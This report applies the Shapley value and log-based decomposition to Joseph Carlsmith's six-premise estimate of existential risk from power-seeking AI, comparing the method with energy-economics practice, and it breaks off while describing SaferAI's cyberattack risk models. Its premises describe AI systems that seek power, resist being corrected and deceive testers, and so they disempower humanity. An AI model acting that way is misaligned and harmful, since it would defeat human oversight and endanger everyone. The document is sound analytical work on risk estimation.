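# Dividing a multi-premise estimate of AI existential risk among its premises with the Shapley value

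## Carlsmith's six premises and the Shapley value

An existential catastrophe is usually defined as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or another irreversible loss. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and a few have tried to estimate the probability. One method is to break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The argument has six steps, or premises, and their probabilities multiply to about 5%.

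Readers of that figure will usually want to know which of the six numbers is responsible for it. The Shapley value is a rule for answering such questions. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. Economists now use it to split shared costs, and statisticians use it to split a model's prediction among its input variables. With a chain of premises, it splits the change that the six estimates make to the probability of the conclusion.

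### The argument and its numbers

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that seek power. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended may have reason to take power from people and to resist when they try to take it back. He focuses on systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over humans would lead to.

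All six premises have a deadline of 2070, which Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true. The short labels in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises the argument but treats Carlsmith's version as a leading statement of it.

| Premise | What it claims, for the years up to 2070 | Assumes | Estimate | Product so far |
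|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | nothing | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above, say, $1 trillion | 1–3 | 65% | 13.52% |
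| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.41% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.14% |

Carlsmith published the six estimates and rounded their product to about 5%. The exact product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051376, or 5.14%. The running products in the last column and all the Shapley values and shares were calculated from his estimates for this report.

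Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied only because each one after the first is conditional on the premises listed in the column headed "Assumes". The probability that several claims are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for arguing about them one by one, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would be valid only if the claims were independent, and they plainly are not. Carlsmith puts Power-Seeking at 65% largely because he is assuming the two premises before it. If dangerous systems are both tempting to deploy and much easier to build than safe ones, somebody will probably deploy them.

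Carlsmith explains his other numbers in varying depth. The 65% for Possibility is a forecast about AI progress that the report does not argue for, and he tells readers with other forecasts to use their own. He gives Incentives 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful or necessary for many of the tasks people want done. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will be good enough.

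Carlsmith discusses Alignment Difficulty at the greatest length and is most hesitant about its probability. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only the inputs a system would encounter in use, and there he can imagine training against visible power-seeking helping a great deal and ordinary testing catching many of the failures. Deception by the systems, competition between developers, or overconfidence among people with a very profitable system could undermine these safeguards.

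Disempowerment requires the whole of humanity to lose control permanently, which is far worse than a trillion dollars of damage, or roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thinks the world might well bring the problem under control before it grew that large. He also thinks that a world which had already let a trillion dollars of damage happen would be in poor shape, so he puts the premise at 40%. He puts Catastrophe at 95% and says he has not thought about it very much. Some people doubt that premise because they suspect that AI systems might make something good of the future without us.

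### How firmly Carlsmith holds the 5%

Carlsmith calls his estimate subjective and highly unstable, and says the premises lack the precision that a prediction market would need. When he gave all the premises low-end probabilities, their product was about 0.1%, and with high-end probabilities it was about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

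Carlsmith notes that the same kind of catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" to cover the other routes, though he admits he has no principled way to choose the amount. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI systems.

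Other doubts concern the method. People may find it hard to imagine really believing the earlier premises when they estimate a later one, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case every additional premise lowers the product. Because of these concerns, Carlsmith adds a shorter version with three premises, which also comes to about 5%. But he points out that an argument with very few premises can err in the opposite direction by hiding how many things have to go wrong together. He also has reservations about his own conclusion, because he is generally suspicious of detailed visions of the future, which feel to him like "a very specific way things could go", and because he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

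In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%. The note contains no new numbers for the premises, and his later public figures are also totals, so the six estimates from 2021 remain the ones to divide. In 2023, introducing a shorter version of the report, he repeated the figure of more than 10% and described the premises in words, calling feasibility "more likely than not" and the difficulty of alignment "quite plausible". *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), about his move to the AI company, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's entire future, which is a somewhat different claim and has no 2070 deadline.

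Carlsmith's 65% estimate for Possibility by 2070 now looks low. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 50% chance by 2034, and 75% by 2045, of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, though this is not quite Carlsmith's definition. Shorter timelines cannot fully explain his revision, however. With Possibility at 100% and the other five premises unchanged, the product is only 7.9%, and adding two points for other routes would still leave the total just short of 10%. Another estimate probably changed too. Raising Alignment Difficulty alone from 40% to 78% would be enough, as would the same rise in Disempowerment or smaller rises in several premises.

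### Why divide the product at all

Carlsmith says he gave numbers mainly to convey his best guesses and to make disagreement more productive. Giving each premise a share of the estimate would seem to further both aims. Anyone summarising the argument would like to know which premise matters most. Two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten would like to know where they disagree, and a funder with money for one research project would like to know which premise to spend it on.

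These requests may not be the same. Carlsmith's 95% estimate for Catastrophe barely lowers his product, but superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, later put the premise at 40%. A division that explains why Carlsmith's number is low may therefore not help explain why someone else's is lower. A low estimate also doesn't make a premise worth studying, since the premise may already be well understood. Thorstad chooses to challenge the idea that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power, because the leading arguments for both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking depend on it. No calculation on the six numbers would reveal that dependence.

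### The Shapley value in a two-premise case

Measuring how much a premise changes the result requires a starting value for each premise, used until its estimate replaces it. The starting value might be 0 (false), 1 (certain), 50% (an even chance), or another person's estimate. The premises then move one at a time from their starting values to their estimates. A premise's marginal contribution is the change in the result when that premise moves and the others stay as they are.

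Suppose someone grants that APS systems will be feasible and considers only the next two premises, Incentives at 80% and Alignment Difficulty at 40%. If both premises start at 100%, moving them to these estimates lowers their product from 100% to 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%, a total change of −68 percentage points.

If Incentives comes first, it lowers the product from 100% to 80%, contributing −20 percentage points. Alignment Difficulty then lowers it from 80% to 32%, contributing −48. If Alignment Difficulty comes first, it lowers the product from 100% to 40%, contributing −60, and Incentives contributes only the remaining −8.

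| Order of moves | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives first | −20 | −48 | −68 |
| Alignment Difficulty first | −8 | −60 | −68 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −14 | −54 | −68 |
| Share of the total | 20.6% | 79.4% | 100% |

The same estimate of 80% costs 20 points in one order and 8 in the other, because in a product each premise removes a fraction of whatever remains when its turn comes. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the Shapley value takes the average of the two. A premise's share is its Shapley value divided by the total change. (The order of moves has nothing to do with the order of the argument. Alignment Difficulty still assumes Incentives, and its 40% means the same thing in both rows.)

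With more premises the recipe is the same but the orders multiply: six premises can move in 720 of them. The general formula saves some labour by grouping the orders according to which premises have already moved:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of premise i, n is the number of premises, and S runs over every set of premises that excludes i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of premises in S, and v(S) is the result when the premises in S have their estimated values and the others are at their starting points. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders in which exactly the premises in S move before i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i in those orders. With six premises, each premise has 32 such sets, and the weights range from 1/6, when i moves first or last, down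 to 1/60 for each set of two or three premises.

### What singles this rule out

The Shapley value, which averages over orders, owes its standing to Shapley's proof that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once.

The Shapley values must add up to the total change. In the example, −14 and −54 add up to −68, and the shares add up to 100%.

Two premises must receive equal Shapley values if they would change the result by the same amount, whichever other premises had already moved. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment both stand at 40%, so if they start from the same probability, they receive the same share of Carlsmith's product. The Shapley value depends only on these numbers, so it doesn't matter that one premise is a judgement about how hard safe systems are to build and the other about whether the world would contain the damage.

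A premise that never changes the result has a Shapley share of zero. Some readers will think the sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity is an existential catastrophe, is true by definition. If they set both its starting probability and its final probability to 100%, its share is zero.

The remaining axiom, additivity, is the least intuitive of the four. It requires that when one result is the sum of two others, a premise's value for the total equals the sum of its values for the two parts. For example, Carlsmith's route to catastrophe and one in which APS systems appear without strong incentives cannot both happen, so the probability of catastrophe by either route is the sum of their probabilities. Possibility's contribution to that total must equal the sum of its contributions to the two probabilities.

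The axioms determine a single division only after someone has chosen which quantity to divide and where the premises start, and they don't help with either choice. The choice of quantity affects how additivity applies, because the probabilities of exclusive routes add, but their logarithms and odds do not.

### Four scales

The quantity to divide can be expressed on several scales, all of which describe the same likelihood of catastrophe. On the probability scale, it is the product of the premises' probabilities, 0.0514 for Carlsmith, and contributions are in percentage points. On the log-probability scale, it is the natural logarithm of that product, −2.97, so halving a probability counts the same whether it starts at 80% or 8%. On the odds scale, it is the probability that the catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it does not, P/(1 − P), which is 0.0542, or about 1 to 18.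 On the log-odds scale, it is the natural logarithm of the odds, −2.92, so a change near 0% counts as much as its mirror image near 100%.

The choice of scale can matter a lot. A fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 10% to 5% are both five points on the probability scale. On the log-probability scale, the second is nearly 13 times as large as the first, because it halves the probability while the first reduces it by only about 5%. On the odds scale, the first is 171 times as large as the second, because the odds drop from 19 to 9 in the first and from about 0.11 to 0.05 in the second. On the log-odds scale, the two are equal, at 0.75 each.

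A Shapley calculation uses changes of this kind, each starting from a higher or lower position depending on which premises have already moved. A premise could therefore have a large share on one scale and a small share on another, even though every estimate stays the same. Does any one of Carlsmith's premises rank first often enough, across reasonable choices of scale and starting point, to count as the one that drives his conclusion?

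## Shares on the probability scale

The shares that the Shapley value gives Carlsmith's six premises depend heavily on the choice between two natural starting points. If every premise starts out false, the probability of catastrophe is zero, and the Shapley value divides the rise of 5.14 percentage points to his estimate of 5.14%. If every premise starts out certain, the probability is 100%, and the Shapley value divides the fall of 94.86 points to the same estimate.

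### The rise from zero

Suppose the probabilities of all six premises start at 0 and change to their estimated values one at a time. The product stays at 0 through the first five changes because at least one factor is still 0. The sixth change raises it to 5.14%, and that whole increase is attributed to whichever premise changes last.

The general proof is short. Let there be n premises, and let P be the product of their estimates.

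- The result is 0 as long as any premise is still at 0, and P once all of them have moved.
- Premise i therefore has a marginal contribution of P if it moves last, and 0 otherwise.
- It moves last in (n − 1)! of the n! orders, which is a fraction 1/n.
- Its Shapley value is therefore P/n.

With six premises, each one gets 5.1376/6 = 0.86 percentage points, a share of one sixth regardless of its individual estimate. Catastrophe, at 95%, gets the same as Alignment Difficulty, at 40%. If Carlsmith had put Alignment Difficulty at 80%, the product would have doubled to 10.3% and each premise's value to 1.71 points, but every share would still be one sixth.

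Some social scientists prefer not to divide a joint effect like this. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If we add the ingredients one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, the last one gets credit for the whole cup. She recommends reporting the joint effect as a separate item. For the rise from zero, all 5.14 points would then go under "joint effect" and none under any premise. A reader would seem to lose little, since the equal sixths reflect only the number of premises and the fact that all of them are necessary.

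### The fall from certainty

When we start from certainty, the estimates do affect the shares. The doubt about each premise is 1 − p, where p is its estimated probability. Carlsmith's appendix lists these doubts because it restates the argument from the hopeful side, as six ways for things to go right. In the order of the premises, they are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and together they imply a chance of about 95% of avoiding the scenario. The Shapley value divides this fall of about 95 percentage points among the premises.

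For a product, the size of the fall due to premise i is

φ_i = (1 − p_i) · ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} (1 − t(1 − p_j)) dt

The symbol ∏_{j≠i} means the product over every premise except i, and the integral averages the result over t from 0 to 1. The formula gives the fall as a positive number, so the Shapley value is the negative of that number. In the earlier example with only Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, the formula gives 0.20 × (1 − 0.60/2) = 14 points for Incentives and 0.60 × (1 − 0.20/2) = 54 points for Alignment Difficulty, the same as averaging the two orders.

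To see why the integral equals the average over orders, suppose each premise moves at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. All 720 orders are then equally likely. If premise i moves at time t, each other premise j has already moved with probability t. Premise j multiplies the result by p_j if it has moved and by 1 if it hasn't, so its average factor is (1 − t) + t·p_j = 1 − t(1 − p_j). Because the times are independent, the average of the product is the product of these averages. Premise i then removes a fraction 1 − p_i of that product, and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the average amount it removes across all orders.

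In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) give essentially this explanation for products of any length. They also show that the integral of t^s(1 − t)^(n−s−1) is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight for a set of s premises. They used the shortcut on a statistical model with 396,065 input variables, which has too many sets to list. With six premises the shortcut saves little, since a spreadsheet can easily handle the 32 sets.

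The formula also gives the shares when all six premises change at once instead of in some order. Suppose their probabilities fall together from 100% to their estimates, each at a steady rate, so that halfway through, Alignment Difficulty is at 70% and Catastrophe at 97.5%. At every instant, each premise's share grows by the part of the fall in the overall probability that its own movement causes. The final shares equal the averages over orders. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for products and for a somewhat wider class of functions, but not always outside that class.

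### Alignment Difficulty worked in full

The doubts about the other five premises are 0.35, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Multiplying out the five factors gives

(1 − 0.35t)² (1 − 0.20t)(1 − 0.60t)(1 − 0.05t)
= 1 − 1.55t + 0.8775t² − 0.22213t³ + 0.02380t⁴ − 0.00074t⁵

To integrate from 0 to 1, divide the successive coefficients by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6:

1 − 0.77500 + 0.29250 − 0.05553 + 0.00476 − 0.00012 = 0.46661

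Multiplying by Alignment Difficulty's own doubt, 0.60, gives 0.2800, or 28.00 points. Its share is 28.00/94.86 = 29.5%.

The divisions by 2, 3 and so on split each overlap between doubts evenly among the two, three or more premises involved. In the two-premise example, the doubts of 20% and 60% add up to 80 points, but the product falls by only 68 because the doubts overlap by 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 points. The Shapley value takes half of this overlap off each premise's doubt. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) uses the same even split when a cost is the product of two changing quantities.

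Carlsmith did not divide his estimate this way himself, but his six numbers give the following results. All changes are in percentage points.

| Premise | Estimate | Change if it moves first | Change if it moves last | Shapley value | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | −35.0 | −2.8 | −14.56 | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | −20.0 | −1.3 | −7.87 | 8.3% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | −60.0 | −7.7 | −28.00 | 29.5% |
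| Power-Seeking | 65% | −35.0 | −2.8 | −14.56 | 15.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | −60.0 | −7.7 | −28.00 | 29.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | −5.0 | −0.3 | −1.87 | 2.0% |

The Shapley values add up to −94.86, and the shares to 100% apart from rounding.

Sorting the six estimates from lowest to highest ranks the premises by Shapley share, largest first. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, study the chance that at least one of several devices takes part in a network, which has the same form as the chance that at least one premise fails. In their formula, the difference between two devices' Shapley values is the difference between their probabilities of taking part, multiplied by a positive number. So, of any two premises, the one with the lower estimate always gets the larger share of the fall from certainty.

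The Shapley values are not proportional to the doubt in each premise. Alignment Difficulty has three times as much doubt as Incentives but 3.6 times the Shapley value, and 12 times as much doubt as Catastrophe but 14.9 times the value. This is because when Incentives comes after Alignment Difficulty, 60% of the total is already gone, whereas only 20% is gone when the order is reversed.

A premise's value also depends on estimates that have nothing to do with it. Suppose Carlsmith now took it as certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and left his other five numbers alone. The fall would shrink slightly, to 92.1 points, but Alignment Difficulty's part of it would grow from 28.0 to 32.2 points, and its share from 29.5% to 35.0%. He would not have had to think again about alignment at all. (Logarithms remove this effect from the contributions, though not from the shares.)

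### What the average hides

Alignment Difficulty lowers the estimate by 60 percentage points if it moves first and by 7.7 if it moves last. The average reduction at each position in the order is as follows.

| Position of Alignment Difficulty | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| First | −60.0 |
| Second | −41.4 |
| Third | −28.1 |
| Fourth | −18.7 |
| Fifth | −12.1 |
| Sixth | −7.7 |

Each position accounts for 120 of the 720 orders, and the average of the six figures is the Shapley value, −28.0.

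The two extremes are answers to questions that somebody might ask. Someone who is certain of the other five premises, and then learns that Alignment Difficulty has only a 40% chance of being true, should lower the probability of catastrophe by 60 points. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's estimates, and then learns that Alignment Difficulty is definitely true, should raise it by 7.7 points, from 5.1% to 12.8%. It is much harder to think of a question to which 28.0 points is the answer, because it is an average over mostly hypothetical people who have already taken different doubts into account.

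But neither extreme adds up to the actual fall of 94.86 points. Assigning each premise the fall it causes when it moves first gives a total of 215 points, more than twice the actual fall, while assigning each the fall it causes when it moves last gives only 22.5. Naszodi's approach would keep the 215 points of separate effects and report a joint effect of +120 points beside them, which is larger than the fall itself. This is accurate, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know how the premises share the 94.86 points.

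### Needing a premise and being held down by it

The shares of the rise from zero show which premises are necessary for the risk. All six are equally necessary, because the product is zero if any one of them is false. How much each premise lowers the risk is measured by its share of the fall from certainty. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment together account for 59% of that fall, and Catastrophe accounts for 2%.

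Carlsmith's doubts about Alignment Difficulty account for 29.5% of the gap between his estimate and certain catastrophe. This is not the premise's share of the danger; the premise ranks high because he thinks it may well be false. If he raised its probability to 78%, the product would nearly double, to 10.0%, but the premise's share of the gap would drop to 11.4%.

The Catastrophe premise, by contrast, gets only 2% of the fall because Carlsmith is nearly sure of it. It is still as necessary as any other premise, since someone certain that humanity's permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe would have no risk left under this argument. A low-probability premise gets a large share only when the question is what keeps the risk down.

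### The same division in energy economics

Energy economists have divided changes in a product of several factors this way for decades. Many of them start from the Kaya identity, which the engineer Yoichi Kaya presented to a working group of the UN's climate panel in 1989. Under this identity, carbon dioxide emissions equal population times GDP per person times energy used per unit of GDP times carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. When emissions change between two years, analysts want to know how much of the change to assign to each factor.

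Older methods typically changed one factor while holding the others constant, so the result depended on the order in which the factors were changed (Garrett-Peltier 2018, *Kuznets, Kaya, and Shapley*). They could also leave a residual, a part of the change not assigned to any factor. In *A Shapley decomposition of carbon emissions without residuals*, Albrecht, François and Schoors (2002) say that over long periods with many variables, the residuals could be so large that reliable conclusions were almost impossible. They instead applied the Shapley value to emissions from Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1960 and 1996.

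J. W. Sun had already published a method without residuals in 1998. He split each joint effect equally among the factors that produced it, and did not mention orders or games. Ang, Liu and Chew (2003), in *Perfect decomposition techniques in energy and environmental analysis*, showed that his method is identical to that of Albrecht and colleagues. Some energy economists now call it the S/S method, for Shapley and Sun. In the two-premise example, too, splitting the overlap evenly gives the same values as averaging the two orders.

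De Boer (2008), in *Energy decomposition analysis*, points out that Irving Siegel used the same reasoning in 1945, eight years before Shapley, to divide ratios instead of differences. De Boer's table for six factors has the same 32 combinations and the same weights as the calculation for Carlsmith's six premises.

With three factors, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys, times the price, times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each factor's change by the final values of the other two gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The Shapley value for the price is instead

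11 × [(5 × 1.5 + 4 × 1)/3 + (5 × 1 + 4 × 1.5)/6] = 62.3

The first fraction covers the orders in which the price changes first or last, and the second covers those in which it changes between the other two. The same calculation gives 8.6 for the amount and 15.1 for the exchange rate, and the three values add up to 86.

Garrett-Peltier's results show that such a division can reveal differences between groups with the same total. She applied the method to 132 countries between 2000 and 2010, using emissions per person, which leaves three factors. Emissions per person rose by an average of 15% in both the poorest quarter of countries and the next poorest. In the poorest quarter, income growth added 21 percentage points, better energy efficiency offset 13, and changes in the carbon content of energy added 6. In the next quarter, income growth added 31 points, better efficiency offset 17, and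 changes in carbon content added 1.

These precedents support the arithmetic, but an energy economist divides a change that happened, between measured emissions in 1960 and 1996. Nobody started out certain of all six of Carlsmith's premises and then lowered the estimate to 5.14%. The analyst chooses certainty as the starting point, and another choice, such as 50% for every premise, would give different shares.

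Garrett-Peltier warns that the Kaya identity, even with measured data, is accounting and does not establish causes. She quotes the UN climate panel's caution that the identity's four terms are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent. The same caution applies to Carlsmith's premises, since Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking rest partly on the same idea.

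## Shares on the log-probability scale

On the probability scale, a premise's effect depends on when it moves. On the log-probability scale it is the same in every order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₆

Moving one premise changes only one of the six terms in this sum. If premise i moves from its starting value s_i to its estimate p_i, the sum changes by ln p_i − ln s_i = ln(p_i/s_i). This log ratio does not depend on the other premises.

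When Alignment Difficulty moves first, the probability falls from 100% to 40%. When it moves last, the probability falls from 12.84% to 5.14%. Both moves multiply the probability by 0.4, which changes its natural logarithm by −0.916. This change is the same in all 720 orderings of the six premises, so the Shapley value, which is their average, is also −0.916. A simpler rule that credited each premise only with its effect when it moves first would give the same six figures, and on this scale they would add up to the total.

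In energy economics, too, a factor that multiplies everything else has the same effect in every order. In a 2008 paper, de Boer divides the growth in carbon dioxide emissions from seven Korean industries into factors. Growth in the size of the economy multiplied emissions by 2.107 in every order. The effect of emissions per unit of output varied slightly, from 0.747 to 0.758, because that factor changed differently across industries and the total adds the industries together. Earlier researchers had averaged over all 24 orders of four factors, but de Boer pointed out that they could have set the size of the economy aside and averaged over the six orders of the other three. Every premise in Carlsmith's product behaves like the size of the economy, so no averaging is needed.

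### Carlsmith's shares

If all six premises start from certainty, each log ratio is just the logarithm of the estimate, since ln 1 is 0.

| Premise | Estimate | Log ratio | Halvings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | −0.431 | 0.62 | 14.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | −0.223 | 0.32 | 7.5% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | −0.916 | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | −0.431 | 0.62 | 14.5% |
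| Disempowerment | 40% | −0.916 | 1.32 | 30.9% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | −0.051 | 0.07 | 1.7% |
| All six | 5.14% | −2.97 | 4.28 | 100% |

Natural-log units are easier to picture when converted to halvings of the probability, each of which is 0.693 units. Carlsmith's estimates together halve the probability 4.28 times, from 100% to about 5%, which makes his catastrophe slightly less likely than four heads in a row. Alignment Difficulty accounts for 1.32 of the halvings and Catastrophe for 0.07.

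Alignment Difficulty's 30.9% is a share of the halvings that take the probability from 100% to 5.14%, not a share of the risk. Every premise is necessary, so if this one were certainly false, the whole 5.14% would disappear, not just 30.9% of it. The share also doesn't convert directly into percentage points, because the first halving removes 50 points and the fourth removes only 6.25.

If Carlsmith became certain of Possibility, Alignment Difficulty's share would rise on the log-probability scale, as it would on the probability scale. It would go from 30.9% to 36.1%, because its log ratio would stay at −0.916 while the total would shrink to −2.54.

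For any starting values above zero, the premises rank in the same order on the log-probability scale as on the probability scale, though the gaps between their shares can differ. On both scales, the premise whose estimate is the smallest fraction of its starting value lowers the result most.

### Converting log shares into percentage points

Anyone who prefers percentage points can convert the log ratios with the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). *Comparison of Odyssee methodology for the decomposition of energy consumption variation* (Lapillonne, Pollier and Sudries, 2017) lists the International Energy Agency among its users. Ang (2015), who helped develop LMDI, describes LMDI methods as dominant in energy decomposition analysis. *Energy and environmental studies* (de Boer, 2018) traces the version used here to work on price indexes that Montgomery published in 1929.

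The method uses the logarithmic mean of two different positive numbers a and b:

L(a, b) = (a − b) / (ln a − ln b)

If the product of the premises moves from P₀ to P, premise i receives

Δ_i = L(P, P₀) × ln(p_i/s_i)

The log ratios add up to ln P − ln P₀, which cancels the denominator of L, so the six contributions add up to P − P₀ exactly. For Carlsmith, P₀ is 1 and P is 0.051376:

L = (0.051376 − 1) / (−2.9686 − 0) = 0.3196

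Each natural-log unit is therefore worth 31.96 percentage points. Alignment Difficulty gets 0.3196 × (−0.916) = −0.293, a fall of 29.3 points, against 28.0 points from the probability-scale Shapley value. Disempowerment gets the same 29.3, Possibility and Power-Seeking 13.8 each, Incentives 7.1 and Catastrophe 1.6. Because every log ratio is multiplied by the same number, the shares are still those in the table. (With several industries, each has its own logarithmic mean, and the shares of the total no longer follow so simply.)

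The two methods correspond to different paths for the premises' probabilities. On the probability-scale Shapley value's path, each probability falls at a constant rate in percentage points, which puts Alignment Difficulty at 70% halfway through. On LMDI's path, each probability falls at a constant proportional rate, which puts Alignment Difficulty at 63.2% halfway through. The premise then causes 30.9% of the fall in the overall estimate at every instant. On the Shapley path, more of the premise's proportional decline comes late, when less overall probability remains to be lost, so it receives slightly fewer points.

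*Properties and linkages of some index decomposition analysis methods* (Ang, Huang and Mu, 2009) also puts the methods in separate families. It connects LMDI with the Divisia index, which follows all the factors as they change continuously, and the Shapley value with the Laspeyres index, which changes one factor and holds the others at their starting values.

In practice, the choice of method often makes little difference. De Boer applied both methods to Dutch carbon dioxide emissions, with five factors, and found very similar results. The results are also close for Carlsmith's premises, differing by at most 1.3 points.

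That agreement depends on having no very small estimates. Suppose a sceptic accepts Carlsmith's other five numbers but gives Alignment Difficulty 1%. LMDI assigns the premise 69.1 points of the fall, while the probability-scale Shapley value assigns it 46.2. If the sceptic then lowers the estimate to 0.1%, the LMDI figure rises to 77.1 but the Shapley figure only to 46.6. The Shapley figure hardly changes because the catastrophe was already almost ruled out, while the LMDI figure rises because the catastrophe has become ten times less likely. Neither result is wrong, but anyone using the log scale needs to be able to tell 1% from 0.1%, and it is doubtful that people can do so for a premise like this one.

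### Why no premise can start out false

A premise that starts out false has a probability of 0, which has no logarithm. As a probability approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit, so the rise from "false" to any estimate would be infinite and could not be divided among the premises.

Energy data also contain zeros, and de Boer accepts the usual remedy of replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. *Zero-value problems of the logarithmic mean divisia index decomposition method*, however, shows through tests that the recommended substitutes, between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, can cause significant errors in some data.

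With this remedy, the shares of Carlsmith's premises depend on the substitute. If all six premises start at 1%, the shares range from 15.0% for Alignment Difficulty to 18.5% for Catastrophe, which now ranks first because it rises the most. If the premises start at 10⁻¹⁰, the shares range only from 16.4% to 17.0%. As the substitute shrinks, every share approaches one sixth, the same uninformative result that the Shapley value gives for the rise from zero on the probability scale.

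LMDI has a narrower use than the Shapley value for other reasons too. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wanted a method for any business statistic, and in *Explaining the "Why"* they call LMDI too closely tailored to particular measures. One of their test cases, the number of distinct visitors to a website, is not a product. However, a chain of conditional probabilities above zero meets LMDI's requirements.

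### The SaferAI study of cyberattacks

The log-scale division has also been used for AI risk. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The report presents nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. Each model measures risk as expected economic damage per year, which is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

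The models cover attackers at five levels of skill, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable government operations at level 5.

| Level | Attack | Expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and email fraud | Rises |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rises |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Rises |
| 3 | Denial of service | Rises |
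| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rises |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Falls |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rises |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rises |
| 5 | Espionage | Falls |

An attack's probability of success has the same structure as Carlsmith's argument. The model treats each step of an attack, such as getting into a network or moving through it, as necessary and multiplies the steps' conditional probabilities. Without AI, a ransomware attack on a small company has a 6.4% probability of success. If ten groups make 200 attempts each per year and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, the yearly total is roughly $102 million.

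That case without AI is the baseline for the division. In it, attackers have no AI or get negligible help from it. The team estimated this baseline from incident data, surveys and expert review. The study compares it with two AI-assisted cases. In the first, attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025, as measured by two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The leading AI solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. In the second, the attackers' AI can solve even the hardest tasks in both sets. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects for the model of ransomware against small companies. For the other models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

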